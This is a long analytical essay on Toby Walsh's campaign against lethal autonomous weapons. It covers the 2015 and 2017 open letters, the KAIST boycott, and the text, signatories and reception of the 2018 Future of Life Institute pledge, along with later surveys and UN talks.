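# Toby Walsh and the 2018 Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge

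## Walsh's campaign before the pledge, 2015 to spring 2018

Toby Walsh is a British computer scientist and professor of artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales in Sydney. In July 2018 he helped the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit led by the physicist Max Tegmark, organise a pledge whose signatories promised to take no part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. By then he had spent three years campaigning against such weapons, mostly through open letters, which ask others, usually governments, to act.

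Walsh came to the subject from artificial intelligence research, not military research. He works on automated reasoning, especially constraint programming (finding values that satisfy many conditions at once, as in timetabling), and on social choice, the theory of how groups combine their members' preferences. He had edited the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* and chaired the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), where he released his letters of 2015 and 2017. His standing in the field probably mattered more to the campaign than knowledge of weapons would have, since he was offering governments other researchers' signatures.

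### The weapons and the UN talks

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) select and attack human targets without a person making the final decision. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) gives the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for people who match set criteria and kills them. The letter's definition excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because humans choose their targets. A 2012 Pentagon document, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, similarly described weapons that, once activated, can "seek, select and engage targets" without a human operator stepping in.

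A weapon has a human in the loop if a person must authorise each use of lethal force. An operator who has two seconds to approve a target that the machine has chosen, and who knows nothing else about it, meets this test. Campaigners ask for meaningful human control, a stricter standard under which the person must have enough understanding of an attack, and enough power over it, to be responsible for it. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* described this in August 2015 as the movement's central goal. How much understanding and power are enough remains in dispute, and the Pentagon's own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", does not settle the question.

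States discuss lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty framework from 1980. The main treaty contains general rules, and each of its protocols bans or limits one kind of weapon, such as incendiary devices or blinding lasers. To address a new weapon, the member states generally give a group a mandate to discuss it. The group meets in Geneva and reports back, and the member states then choose whether to negotiate a protocol. They decide by consensus, so a single objector can halt the process at any of these steps.

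The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched in April 2013, pushed autonomous weapons onto the CCW's agenda. Three informal meetings of experts followed between 2014 and 2016. Human Rights Watch (2016) then pressed the member states to set up a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts, which they did that December. After the group first met in November 2017, Ray Acheson of the disarmament organisation Reaching Critical Will complained that most states were ready to act but a minority could stop them (quoted in Conn, 2018, *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*). Scientific American's *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger* names the United States and Russia among the opponents.

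### A company's promise in 2014

On 13 August 2014, a year before Walsh's first letter, the Canadian robot maker Clearpath Robotics became the first company to promise publicly not to develop lethal autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots put the company's staff at 56. According to Robohub (2014), no for-profit robotics firm had backed the campaign before, but nearly 300 roboticists and computer professionals had signed a 2013 petition for a ban, organised by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC).

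Clearpath ruled out weaponised robots that take humans out of the decision loop, according to Design Engineering's *Clearpath Robotics vows ‘No killer robots’*. The firm kept its military clients. Ryan Gariepy, its co-founder and chief technology officer, called such weapons "unwise, unethical", and his letter both made the pledge and called for an international ban. He told CBC Radio he hoped other companies would follow.

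### The 2015 letter

On 28 July 2015 Walsh and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, announced an open letter on autonomous weapons at the opening of IJCAI in Buenos Aires. The signatories thought the weapons feasible "within years, not decades" and wrote that if any major military power pushed ahead with them, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". Unlike nuclear weapons, they argued, autonomous weapons need no costly, hard-to-obtain materials, so every significant power could mass-produce them cheaply. The weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and it would then be only a matter of time before they reached the black market and, through it, terrorists, dictators and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing.

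The signatories also stated a professional motive in the text. They feared that AI weapons would tarnish their field and set off a public backlash against the rest of AI. They compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons.

The signatories asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The word "offensive" means the ban would still allow defensive systems, and the rest of the phrase means it would still allow any weapon that a person properly controls. The signatories did not define "offensive" or "meaningful human control".

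Published signature counts vary with the day and with who is counted. More than 1,000 researchers had signed at the release, according to an article in The Conversation by one of them. A day later, Tegmark (2015) reported over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other signatories in *Open letter on AI weapons*. Walsh (2015), in *We should not dismiss the dangers of 'killer robots' so quickly*, reported more than 2,700 researchers by 14 August. FLI kept the letter open for signature, and its page later showed 34,378 signatures from researchers and others combined. The signatories who made headlines, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, were not from the research field, and in the first days people from outside it outnumbered researchers by about six to one. Walsh wrote that he had "helped" publish and instigate the letter, a more modest description of his role than some later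 press accounts gave.

### The argument over a ban

Objections to the letter came within two days. Galliott (2015), a robotics researcher who had once supported the campaign, called it "misguided and perhaps even reckless" in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them*. The objection that drew the most attention was *We should not ban ‘Killer Robots,’ and here’s why* (Ackerman, 2015), published in IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the engineers' association IEEE.

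Ackerman argued that no ban could hold. Firms have strong commercial reasons to build quadcopters with longer endurance, more autonomy and bigger payloads, which military buyers also want, and Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn’t Ban Killer Robots* quotes his view that nobody is going to stop that research. He also argued that armed robots might come to fight more carefully than soldiers do. Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* reprints a passage in which he says that rules of engagement depend on questions sensors can answer: whether the target has a weapon, whether the weapon is pointing at you, and whether it has been fired. He compared armed robots to self-driving cars, arguing that a car 5 per cent safer than a human driver is worth having even though it sometimes crashes, and that people might be obliged to develop armed robots if they could reduce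 casualties in the same way.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, defended the second claim better in IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, published on 5 August. He argued that soldiers commit war crimes out of revenge, fear, inexperience or pressure for a high body count. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure what it is looking at. Anger does not cloud its judgement, and it could record violations by the humans fighting beside it. Arkin admitted that hard technical problems remained, such as recognising a fighter already out of combat. He thought a ban was premature, though he did not oppose one in principle, and advised campaigners to ask for a moratorium.

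Russell, Tegmark and Walsh answered Ackerman in the same magazine. That October they wrote a joint reply to Sam Wallace, a former US army officer. Tegmark (2015) recounts in *Wallace defends AI weapons* that Wallace had found their proposal "unrealistic and dangerous".

The letter contains most of an answer to Arkin. The benefits he describes depend on a military that wants them and designs for them, while the signatories were worried about later buyers. In Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears* (2018), Walsh said that "there's no program that can't be hacked" and that bad actors will remove whatever safeguards the designers put in. Arkin could still be right about what a careful military could achieve, but this argument makes that question less important than who else gets the technology.

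Enforcement is harder for the campaign. Ackerman and the signatories agreed that the weapons would be cheap and easy to make. The signatories therefore wanted to stop the arms race before it began, but Ackerman thought nobody could. The campaign's answer, given in the article in The Conversation, is stigma: a weapon becomes so disreputable that firms and armies avoid it. The UN protocol on blinding lasers came into force in 1998, and no arms manufacturer sells them, although the underlying technology is still used in eye surgery, for instance. The writer granted that terrorists would ignore a ban on autonomous weapons, but argued that they would have to build the weapons themselves because nobody would be selling them.

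That last step looks weak. The same writer conceded that a few lines of code would turn an autonomous car into an offensive weapon, and if so, having to build your own is not much of an obstacle. The comparison with lasers is also generous to the case for a ban. According to The Cipher Brief, a ban's chances depend on the weapon's availability, danger and usefulness to armies, and restraint requires a clear understanding of what is forbidden. The availability of autonomous weapons counts against a ban, and states had not agreed on how to define them. But armies have sometimes given up weapons, including neutron bombs, without a treaty, so stigma can work on its own. The campaign could reasonably hope for restraint by regular armed forces and their suppliers, but the letter's worst scenarios involve other people.

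### The founders' letter of 2017

Walsh organised his second letter for the next stage of the UN talks, and this time he asked company founders to sign. He released it on 21 August 2017, the day the Group of Governmental Experts was due to meet for the first time. The UN had cancelled that meeting because a few states had not paid their contributions. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons*, counted 116 signatories. They included Musk, Mustafa Suleyman of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and Gariepy of Clearpath. According to Clearpath Robotics (2017), this was the first time AI and robotics companies had taken a joint public stance on the subject.

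In *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, the founders welcome the new expert group, commend its Indian chair, Amandeep Singh Gill, and regret the cancelled meeting. They warn of weapons that despots could turn on innocent populations and that hackers could take over, and they "implore" the member states "to find a way to protect us all from these dangers". The letter does not use the word "ban". Morris noticed that the press release did, giving the group's aim as "a ban on their use internationally", although the letter was "more circumspect".

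His own headline still included the words "Total Ban". Common Dreams' *Demanding Ban on Killer Robots, Tech Experts Warn* (2017) likewise said that the experts were urging the UN to ban the development and use of killer robots, and the following spring Times Higher Education still described the letter as a demand for an outright ban. The soft wording may have made it easier for founders to sign. It also makes a signature on the 2017 letter poor evidence that the signatory wanted a ban, and no evidence of a promise. The founders wrote that they felt "especially responsible" because others might repurpose their technology, but they did not commit to doing anything about it themselves. Gariepy had made such a commitment three years earlier, but the letter did not ask the other founders to do the same.

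### The KAIST boycott

Walsh took a more direct approach in spring 2018, after KAIST, a leading South Korean research university, opened a Research Center for the Convergence of National Defense and Artificial Intelligence with Hanwha Systems, an arms company, on 20 February. The Korea Times wrote that the partners were joining a global competition to develop autonomous arms. *AI Experts Threaten to Boycott a University* (Meyer, 2018) summarises other local reports of AI-based missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters by the end of the year. The choice of partner made matters worse, because Hanwha built cluster munitions, which a UN convention prohibits (South Korea has not joined it), and an automated sentry gun, the SGR-A1.

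Walsh began asking KAIST for an explanation in early March and got no answer. On 4 April, five days before the UN expert group was to meet again, he published an open letter with more than 50 signatories from 30 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Russell. The signatories said they would not visit KAIST, host its researchers or join any project with it until its president assured them that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". Conn lists 57 signatories, but the number is 56 in the statement that ended the boycott.

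KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, replied the same day, after a reporter from Times Higher Education had contacted the university about the letter. He was "saddened", he said, and KAIST had no intention of working on such weapons. The centre would instead develop algorithms for logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training. He also promised, in almost the same words as the letter's demand, that KAIST would do no research on "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". Walsh consulted the other signatories, and they called off the boycott on 9 April, as Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018) reported. Walsh added that AI had legitimate military uses, such as mine clearance, which he called "a perfect job for a robot".

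After a month of private questions had got nowhere, one day of publicity produced a public commitment from KAIST's president. No earlier step in Walsh's campaign had such a quick and visible result. It is unclear how much changed in the laboratory. Discover ran the headline *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project*, but Shin denied that there had ever been a weapons project, and neither his statement nor the signatories' closing one mentions a cancelled project or any outside check on the centre. The threat also depended on KAIST's need for foreign colleagues, and an arms company or a defence ministry has much less to lose from a boycott by professors.

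Walsh still had doubts. He had heard that the centre was working on four autonomous weapons projects, including a submarine, and he thought Shin's first reply left "some questions unanswered". According to IFLScience, he was sceptical that anyone could keep meaningful control of an autonomous submarine on an underwater mission. Shin's promise covered only weapons that lack such control, but the UN talks had not yet produced a definition of "meaningful control", so it was unclear whether such a submarine would break the promise.

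## The pledge of July 2018: text, signatories and reception

The signatories of the July 2018 pledge made a promise about their own conduct. Gariepy had done the same for Clearpath in 2014, but the founders who signed the 2017 letter had not. The full text is fewer than 300 words long and is still on the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) page.

### The text

The signatories accept that AI will play a growing part in military systems, and they want citizens, policymakers and leaders to distinguish acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. They hold that the decision to kill a person "should never be delegated to a machine", and they give both a moral and a pragmatic argument for this position.

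The moral argument is that a machine cannot answer for a killing, so if the machine decides, either someone else takes the blame for a choice they did not make or nobody does. This would hold even if the machine picked its targets more accurately than any soldier, so Arkin's hope for well-behaved robots does not rebut it. A better reply is that the commander who launched the weapon is to blame, as with any other weapon. Richard Moyes, who runs the disarmament group Article 36 and coined the phrase "meaningful human control", addressed this reply at the end of July in the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* (2018). A commander who sends a weapon over a small area for a short time can foresee roughly what it will hit. As the area and the time grow, Moyes argued, the commander knows less about each use of force, until the judgement a commander is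 legally expected to make means very little.

The signatories' pragmatic argument is that autonomous weapons remove the "risk, attributability, and difficulty" of killing, because the attacker puts no soldiers in danger, can stay anonymous and needs few people. Walsh explained in the podcast that an autonomous weapon sends no radio signal that leads back to a base, and that opening up a captured one will not show who launched it. In Gizmodo's *Thousands of Top AI Experts Vow to Never Build Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a member of FLI, said this made the weapons a "perfect tool" for terrorists and rogue states, and that the military powers developing them might end up handing their own power to such groups. In The Sunday Guardian's *Toby Walsh, AI expert, is racing to stop the killer robots*, Walsh gives the example of a drone attack on a Russian-Syrian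 base by attackers nobody had identified. But if attackers could already stay anonymous with the drones of that time, full autonomy may add less to the problem than the signatories suggest.

The signatories also fear that "the unilateral actions of a single group" could start an arms race that no existing institution could manage. By that reasoning, a promise from some researchers cannot prevent the race, because anyone else could still start it. The signatories seem to have recognized this, since they call on governments for "strong international norms, regulations and laws" and present their own promise as what they can do until these exist. The word "ban" appears only in a note below the text, where FLI lists the countries that had endorsed one.

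The signatories pledged to "neither participate in nor support" developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. This is wider than the position China had taken at the UN in April. Walsh noted that China called for a ban on deploying the weapons but did not mention developing them. "Participate in" is fairly clear, but the signatories did not define "support", which could mean investing in a weapons maker, selling it parts or advising it, or could mean much less. Conn (2018), in *About the LAWS Pledge*, quotes a simpler commitment from the AI company Lucid, which signed the pledge and said it would not allow any of its AI technology to be used "for weaponry", autonomous or otherwise.

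Some of the press missed what was new about the pledge. The headline of TechCentral.ie's *AI experts promise not to develop autonomous weapons… again* (2018) treats the 2017 letter as an earlier pledge. TechRadar's *Elon Musk and fellow tech giants pledge to only use AI* described the pledge far too broadly, as a promise not to use AI to develop any weapons.

The text has large gaps. Its only definition of lethal autonomous weapons is a passing phrase about weapons "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention". Ariel Conn gave a fuller definition in FLI's press release, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018). She limits the term to weapons that kill people without a person making the final decision, and excludes systems that only defend against other weapons. The signatories did not sign that definition, however.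 The text names no one to check whether signatories keep their word, sets no penalty for breaking it and has no procedure for leaving. It is also unclear whether a university's signature commits each of its professors, or whether a company's promise survives a change of owner.

### The launch and Walsh's reasons

Tegmark announced the pledge on 18 July 2018 at IJCAI in Stockholm, a conference that drew more than 5,000 researchers. The Swedish AI Society and the European Association for AI, which had helped organise the conference, both signed it. Tegmark was pleased that AI leaders were "shifting from talk to action". He compared autonomous weapons to bioweapons and wanted the world to treat them the same way. The UN expert group was to meet again in August, and the signatories hoped their pledge would encourage states to make their own.

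Conn calls Walsh "another key organizer", and Australian Defence Magazine credits him with co-organising the pledge. He was also one of its main spokesmen. He said in the press release that machines "do not have the ethics" to decide who lives and who dies, and he urged organisations as well as individuals to sign.

He gave a fuller account in the podcast, where he called himself "a bit of an accidental activist". Prototype weapons had first alarmed him because he knew how limited the technology was. For the next ten years or so, his main worry was what he called "stupid AI", meaning machines that cannot tell a fighter from a civilian or judge whether the harm to civilians is out of proportion to the military gain. Once the machines became competent, he would worry instead about the speed and duration of wars and, again, about bad actors removing the safeguards.

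Walsh also had strategic and professional reasons. He had told audiences in South Korea that autonomous weapons would make their country less safe, because North Korea could get them far more easily than it had got nuclear weapons. He had also warned them that an attack the South could not fend off might escalate into a nuclear war. He still feared the public backlash that he and the other signatories had warned of in 2015. In his view, public distrust of genetically modified crops had deprived the world of much of their benefit, and he thought the same could happen with AI if people saw it used against civilians. He did not expect regulation to hold back peaceful research, just as the ban on chemical weapons had not held back chemistry.

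Walsh did not think that a pledge, or even a treaty, would stop everyone. A determined builder could still make an autonomous weapon, just as a determined chemist can still make poison gas. In *Regulating the Third Revolution in Warfare*, Walsh points out that chemical weapons are cheap and easy to produce, but states banned them anyway. States deter violators by military, economic and diplomatic means, rather than by keeping chemical weapons of their own. His more modest aim was to keep arms companies from selling autonomous weapons openly. *It's not too late to save the world from killer robots*, in Gulf News, argues similarly that people occasionally use chemical weapons, but the world would hardly be better if arms companies could sell them.

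### Who signed

At the launch, FLI counted more than 160 AI-related companies and organisations from 36 countries, and 2,400 individuals from 90. Australian Defence Magazine gives 150 companies, TechRadar 172 organisations, and WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons* more than 170. FLI was still collecting signatures, which may explain some of the differences. By the end of the month it had over 220 organisations and 2,800 individuals. In August 2026 its page showed 5,218 signatures, without separating organisations from people, so the pledge gathered roughly half of its signatures in the first two weeks.

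The split between organisations and individuals matters more to what the pledge could achieve than the total number of signatories. The organisations listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* include Google DeepMind, University College London, Clearpath Robotics and two leading Canadian research institutes, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute. DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, also signed as individuals. Elon Musk signed only as an individual, although his entry gives his positions at SpaceX and Tesla. Jeff Dean, then head of research at Google, also signed only as an individual, along with a Google vice-president and dozens of the company's engineers.

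Google, SpaceX and Tesla are not among the organisations that signed, though a "TeslaVision Corporation" is. Dean therefore committed himself but not Google. He could refuse to work on an autonomous weapon, but a colleague who had not signed could do the work instead. A chief executive's signature ought to count for more, since he can hardly approve a weapons project without supporting it. But the text does not mention executives, and his promise would no longer affect the company once he left.

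Many of the listed organisations had no evident connection with weapons, including the Sisters of St. Francis, an architecture firm, a meditation institute and the California Transhumanist Party. Solarcentury, a British solar energy firm, also signed. Leggett, in *2,600 scientists, including 3 Google DeepMind co-founders, sign pledge*, defends the firm's relevance by citing a project on the US border with Mexico as evidence that solar power could one day form part of a killer robot system. Two entries read "founder" and "Journal", apparently because people misread the form, and at least two companies appear twice. The individual signatories include a barista, a dentist and a merchant navy captain who gives his occupation as defence contractor.

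The pledge restrains only signatories who might otherwise have built such weapons, though support from others, such as nuns and architects, may help the campaign make the weapons disreputable. Clearpath, which had military customers, gave something up by signing, and DeepMind and the academic vision and robotics laboratories potentially did too. No major arms manufacturer signed, so the pledge could not directly serve Walsh's aim of keeping such companies from selling the weapons. Researchers in mainland China were also hard to reach, which is a serious limit for a text that warns of an arms race. Walsh said that colleagues there sympathised in private but that speaking out might be "a career-killing move", and that the campaign had found signatories in Hong Kong instead.

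### How the pledge was meant to work

Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal deep-learning researcher, expected the pledge to work through shame. He told the Guardian, in remarks reprinted by Common Dreams, that this approach had worked for landmines. The United States never signed the treaty against them, but because of the treaty and public shaming, "American companies have stopped building land mines." If Bengio is right, stigma can influence companies even when their government has not accepted a ban.

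The landmine campaign is a real precedent, but it had the advantages of a treaty, which Bengio credits alongside the shaming, and of existing victims. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had worked on the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy and had just published a book on the subject, said on the Future of Life Institute podcast that landmines were maiming and killing people every day when campaigners demanded action, whereas autonomous weapons were still largely hypothetical. While waiting to discuss the pledge on CNN, he told someone in the break room that some AI scientists had written a letter "saying they weren't going to build killer robots". He thought that, to many people, this did not sound like a near-term problem.

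Shaming a company also requires knowing what it has made. A landmine is easy to recognise, but autonomy may be only a mode in a weapon's software. Scharre had asked the manufacturer of the Harop, an Israeli drone that crashes into its targets, whether the drone could attack without human approval, as an earlier model could. The company was "not particularly forthcoming", and he still did not know.

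Lucy Suchman, a professor at Lancaster University and a signatory, was more concerned with what individual researchers should do. Common Dreams quotes her as saying that if she were developing technology that might be useful for recognising targets, such as machine vision, she would keep track of how others used it and speak out against its use in automated target recognition. She would also refuse to help build it into an autonomous weapon, either directly or as an adviser. The refusal is a fair reading of the pledge's phrase "participate in", but the tracking and speaking out go well beyond the text and would take far more effort than signing did.

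### Scharre's criticism

On the day of the launch, Scharre told The Verge that the pledge was unlikely to affect international policy (report carried by MacSurfer, 2018). He saw a lack of "sustained engagement from AI researchers in explaining to policymakers why they are concerned". He said that most governments already agreed with the pledge's main promise, and that at least 30 countries had supervised autonomous weapons to defend against rockets and missiles. The dispute, he said, was about the cases in between, on which he found FLI's press release "somewhat ambiguous".

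The complaint about engagement is unfair to Walsh, who had attended the UN meeting in April and put his case in South Korea. It is harder to answer for the other 2,400 signatories, who could sign and do nothing more. The complaint has also persisted, and *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) still calls for AI researchers to take part at every stage of regulation and for a definition based on how the systems behave.

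Scharre's point about the middle cases is stronger. At the Pentagon, he had found it hard to turn the principle that humans should choose the targets into instructions for engineers. A missile that searches one square kilometre for one minute, after a person has spotted a tank there, is still under that person's control, but one that searches a thousand square kilometres for eight hours is a different kind of weapon. The limit has to be somewhere between the two, and it will differ between tanks in a city and ships at sea.

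Scharre cared about such limits for historical reasons. In the Second World War the European powers held large stocks of poison gas but did not use it on the battlefield against each other. They also tried at first not to bomb each other's cities, but that restraint collapsed after a German crew strayed off course and bombed London by mistake. Scharre's explanation is that "no gas" is a clear limit and "only military targets" is not. He also thought that whether a limit is legally binding matters surprisingly little, which is encouraging for supporters of a voluntary pledge. The pledge does less well on clarity because, although its principle is as simple as "no gas", nobody had negotiated definitions from which an engineer could tell where it applies.

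The Verge's reporter replied that collective action had just worked twice. Google had published guidelines promising not to develop AI weapons after employees protested against its work on drone software for the Pentagon, and KAIST had given way to Walsh's boycott in April. The reporter conceded that both remained free to do other military work, but said a limited promise was better than none. That seems right, but the two cases are weak support for the pledge. Google's staff and KAIST's foreign colleagues each put pressure on a specific institution that depended on them, while the pledge's signatories made no demand of any particular company and threatened nothing.

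### Three test cases

The Verge's report describes a gun turret that picks out people as targets but fires only when a human approves. Suppose the operator approves every shot out of habit. The turret falls outside the pledge's phrase "without human intervention" because someone does intervene, and on paper a person makes the final decision, as Conn's definition requires. But in practice the machine chooses whom to kill, which is what the signatories said they opposed. Moyes considered such "pro forma human engagement" insufficient. The 2015 letter would have covered the turret better, because its signatories asked for a ban on weapons "beyond meaningful human control". FLI later returned to that wording in *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons* (Jones 2020), which defines the weapons by the lack of "meaningful human control". The pledge's text is looser than both the letter and Jones's definition,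 and a signatory could build the turret and sincerely deny having broken a promise. The builder may not know how the turret will be used, since the operator develops the habit only after delivery.

A missile-defence system that shoots down incoming rockets on its own selects and engages targets without human intervention. Conn's reading still excludes it from the pledge, because she takes "lethal" to imply killing a human. Her reading fits the rest of the text, which is concerned with taking human life, and a signatory could work on such a system in good conscience. Weapons that attack objects near people are harder to classify. The Harpy, the Harop's predecessor, hunts for radars, and as Scharre pointed out, anyone standing next to the radar will probably die. It does not target people, but it does more than defend against other weapons, so Conn's definition leaves its status unsettled.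 Moyes, whose organisation also signed, later gave a broader definition in evidence to the UK Parliament, describing an autonomous weapons system as one whose sensors determine exactly where and when it applies force. That definition covers both the Harpy and the missile-defence system, although he did not say that every such system should be illegal.

Published vision research is the case most likely to affect an ordinary signatory. As Walsh said, the algorithms that let a self-driving car avoid pedestrians are much the same as those that would let a drone find and kill fighters. Suppose a signatory publishes a better pedestrian detector and a weapons maker adopts it two years later. She has not participated in making the weapon, but she may have supported it. If unintended help counts as support, almost anyone who publishes useful vision research risks breaking the pledge, and few of the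 academic signatories could honestly have signed. Most of them presumably assumed that support has to be intended, in which case she has kept her promise even though the weapons maker is using her method. Suchman would expect her to object publicly once she found out, but the pledge does not require it.

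## Researchers' views and the UN talks after the pledge, 2018 to 2026

The pledge's organisers hoped to influence other researchers and governments as well as the signatories. Walsh urged other researchers to join, and the signatories asked governments for laws. In 2019 most of the machine learning researchers who answered a survey question on lethal autonomous weapons strongly opposed work on them, though they may well have held that view before the pledge. Governments agreed on a text defining the weapons in September 2026, but two months later they failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

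### What machine learning researchers thought

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They emailed 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, and 524 of them (17 per cent) completed at least part of the questionnaire. Each respondent saw two of three military uses of AI, chosen at random. For weapons, they asked whether the respondent supported or opposed researchers in the country where they worked developing lethal autonomous weapons for that country's military.

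Of those who saw this question, 58 per cent strongly opposed such work. The average answer was −1.3 on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). Only 20 per cent strongly opposed surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and only 6 per cent strongly opposed logistics software for the military. The average answer on logistics software was slightly supportive.

Of the researchers who opposed work on the weapons, three-quarters said they would avoid such a project if their own organisation took it up, and 42 per cent said they would resign or threaten to. That 42 per cent made up 31 per cent of everyone who saw the question about weapons. Most respondents had never faced this situation, and resigning is harder than saying in a survey that one would. The respondents were also more likely to work in academia than the researchers who did not reply, and they had weaker citation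 records, although Zhang and colleagues found no worrying degree of bias overall.

The questionnaire defined the weapons as systems that, once a human has activated them, are "capable of targeting and firing on their own". This definition is broader than Conn's reading of the pledge because it includes missile-defence systems that shoot down rockets. Someone who strongly opposed drones that hunt people but accepted missile defence might have given a milder answer, so opposition to the weapons the pledge covers could be higher than 58 per cent.

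None of this shows that the pledge changed anyone's mind. Zhang and colleagues asked the question once, 14 months after the launch, and report no earlier answers for comparison. None of their published questions covers whether respondents had signed the pledge or heard of it. An earlier survey would not have isolated the pledge's effect either, because Google's staff protested against the company's drone work for the Pentagon in the same few months of 2018. Respondents knew about that dispute or read about it in the questionnaire, and 59 per cent of them supported Google's decision to withdraw.

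Researchers' existing views may also have influenced who signed, since people who oppose a weapon are the most likely to sign a pledge against it. Stuart Russell had been in the campaign for years when he signed, and traces his involvement to a February 2013 email in which Human Rights Watch asked him to support a new campaign against killer robots (Russell 2022). Thousands of researchers had also signed the 2015 letter, so the pledge probably recorded an opinion that was already common in the field.

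### When researchers' activism works

In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) examined cases between 2013 and 2019 in which AI researchers and technology workers got what they wanted, and offered two explanations. They could influence officials as experts while the subject was new and uncertain, provided that they had access to the people in charge and broadly agreed among themselves. They also had bargaining power as employees because their scarce skills made them hard to replace. He concluded that future success would depend on whether the community stayed united and talent stayed scarce.

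Belfield discusses the 2015 and 2017 letters and the KAIST boycott but not the pledge. His first explanation suggests the pledge should have helped somewhat. It showed that prominent researchers at rival institutions agreed, and it came less than a year after the UN expert group first met, when the terms of the debate were still unsettled. But officials consult experts for technical advice, and the signatories gave them very little, not even a full definition of the weapons.

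The second explanation is less favourable. In an appendix, Belfield treats AI workers, managers and the government in the United States as three parties that must all agree before widespread work on autonomous weapons can begin. The pledge looks like an attempt to use the workers' veto in advance. It could succeed only if employers could not find enough people who had not signed. Estimates of the number of AI specialists at the time ranged from 22,400 to 300,000. Even if all 2,800 individuals who had signed by the end of July 2018 had been specialists, they would have been an eighth of the lowest estimate and less than 1 per cent of the highest. A weapons project may need only a few dozen engineers. Belfield also expected the supply of talent to grow.

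Resignations would put more pressure on an employer than signatures do. Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16 per cent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of technology workers generally. But the pledge does not clearly require anyone to resign. A signatory who reads "support" narrowly can keep her job when her employer takes on a weapons contract, as long as she refuses to join the project.

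### Why landmines are a poor model

Bengio had expected the pledge to work as the landmine campaign did, by shaming companies. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer (2020) doubt that this model suits autonomous weapons. They compare the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots with the earlier campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers, and find that it took both its main argument and the kind of treaty it wanted from them.

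Opponents of landmines argued that the mines cannot distinguish a soldier from a child. The Campaign likewise argued that autonomous weapons could not distinguish fighters from civilians, but better software might one day enable them to do so, while landmines will never gain that ability. A ban is also a difficult form of treaty for autonomous weapons, because it works best on an object that everyone can recognise, and a mode in a weapon's software is not such an object.

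Rosert and Sauer therefore recommend arguing that letting a machine decide who dies violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. They want states to make human control a legal requirement instead of banning a category of weapon. They also recommend pressing for the CCW to decide by majority vote instead of consensus.

The pledge came two years before Rosert and Sauer gave their advice, but it follows the first piece fairly well, because its moral argument does not depend on machines making mistakes. Walsh's own warnings about "stupid AI" are more likely to lose force as software improves. The pledge does have the weakness described in Rosert and Sauer's second point. Signatories promise to avoid a category of weapon, so they have to tell which weapons belong to it, which is difficult with a gun turret whose operator approves every shot. They could instead have promised never to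 work on a weapon without a stated minimum of human control, but that would have been harder to draft and probably harder to get 2,400 people to sign.

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is a more encouraging precedent. States agreed to it before armies had brought the lasers into general use, so a campaign can succeed without thousands of victims. But Rosert and Sauer point out that people already understood and feared blindness. Autonomous weapons cause the same wounds as other weapons, so campaigners have no distinctive injury to cite.

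### The 2019 roadmap

In 2019 Walsh wrote a policy roadmap with Arkin, Scharre, Russell and others, who held differing views on a ban. They presented it that October in *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation*. The group accepted that the weapons pose legal, moral and strategic problems, and also that AI could "improve compliance with the laws of war and reduce non-combatant harm". Arkin had argued the second point against Walsh and his allies for years.

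The group proposed a moratorium, which Arkin had already recommended to campaigners in 2015 as an alternative to a ban. Both sides could accept it because it postponed their disagreement. Walsh could hope that the halt would become permanent, while Arkin could hope that research in the meantime would produce weapons worth allowing. It was still a concession for Walsh, because the pledge says that the decision to kill should "never" pass to a machine and sets no date for reconsidering this. The concession did not break the pledge, which governs his own conduct, because the roadmap was advice to governments.

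The roadmap, which Scharre helped write, also partly addresses his complaint that AI researchers did not engage with policymakers. It had no more visible success with governments than the pledge did, and states did not adopt a moratorium.

### Growing majorities without a treaty

In April 2018, three months before the pledge, 26 states backed a ban. The pledge's web page later listed 30, and the number was still 30 in the spring of 2020. The expert group continued to meet in Geneva. In November 2019 the CCW's members asked it to consider aspects of a "normative and operational framework", but did not ask it to draft a treaty.

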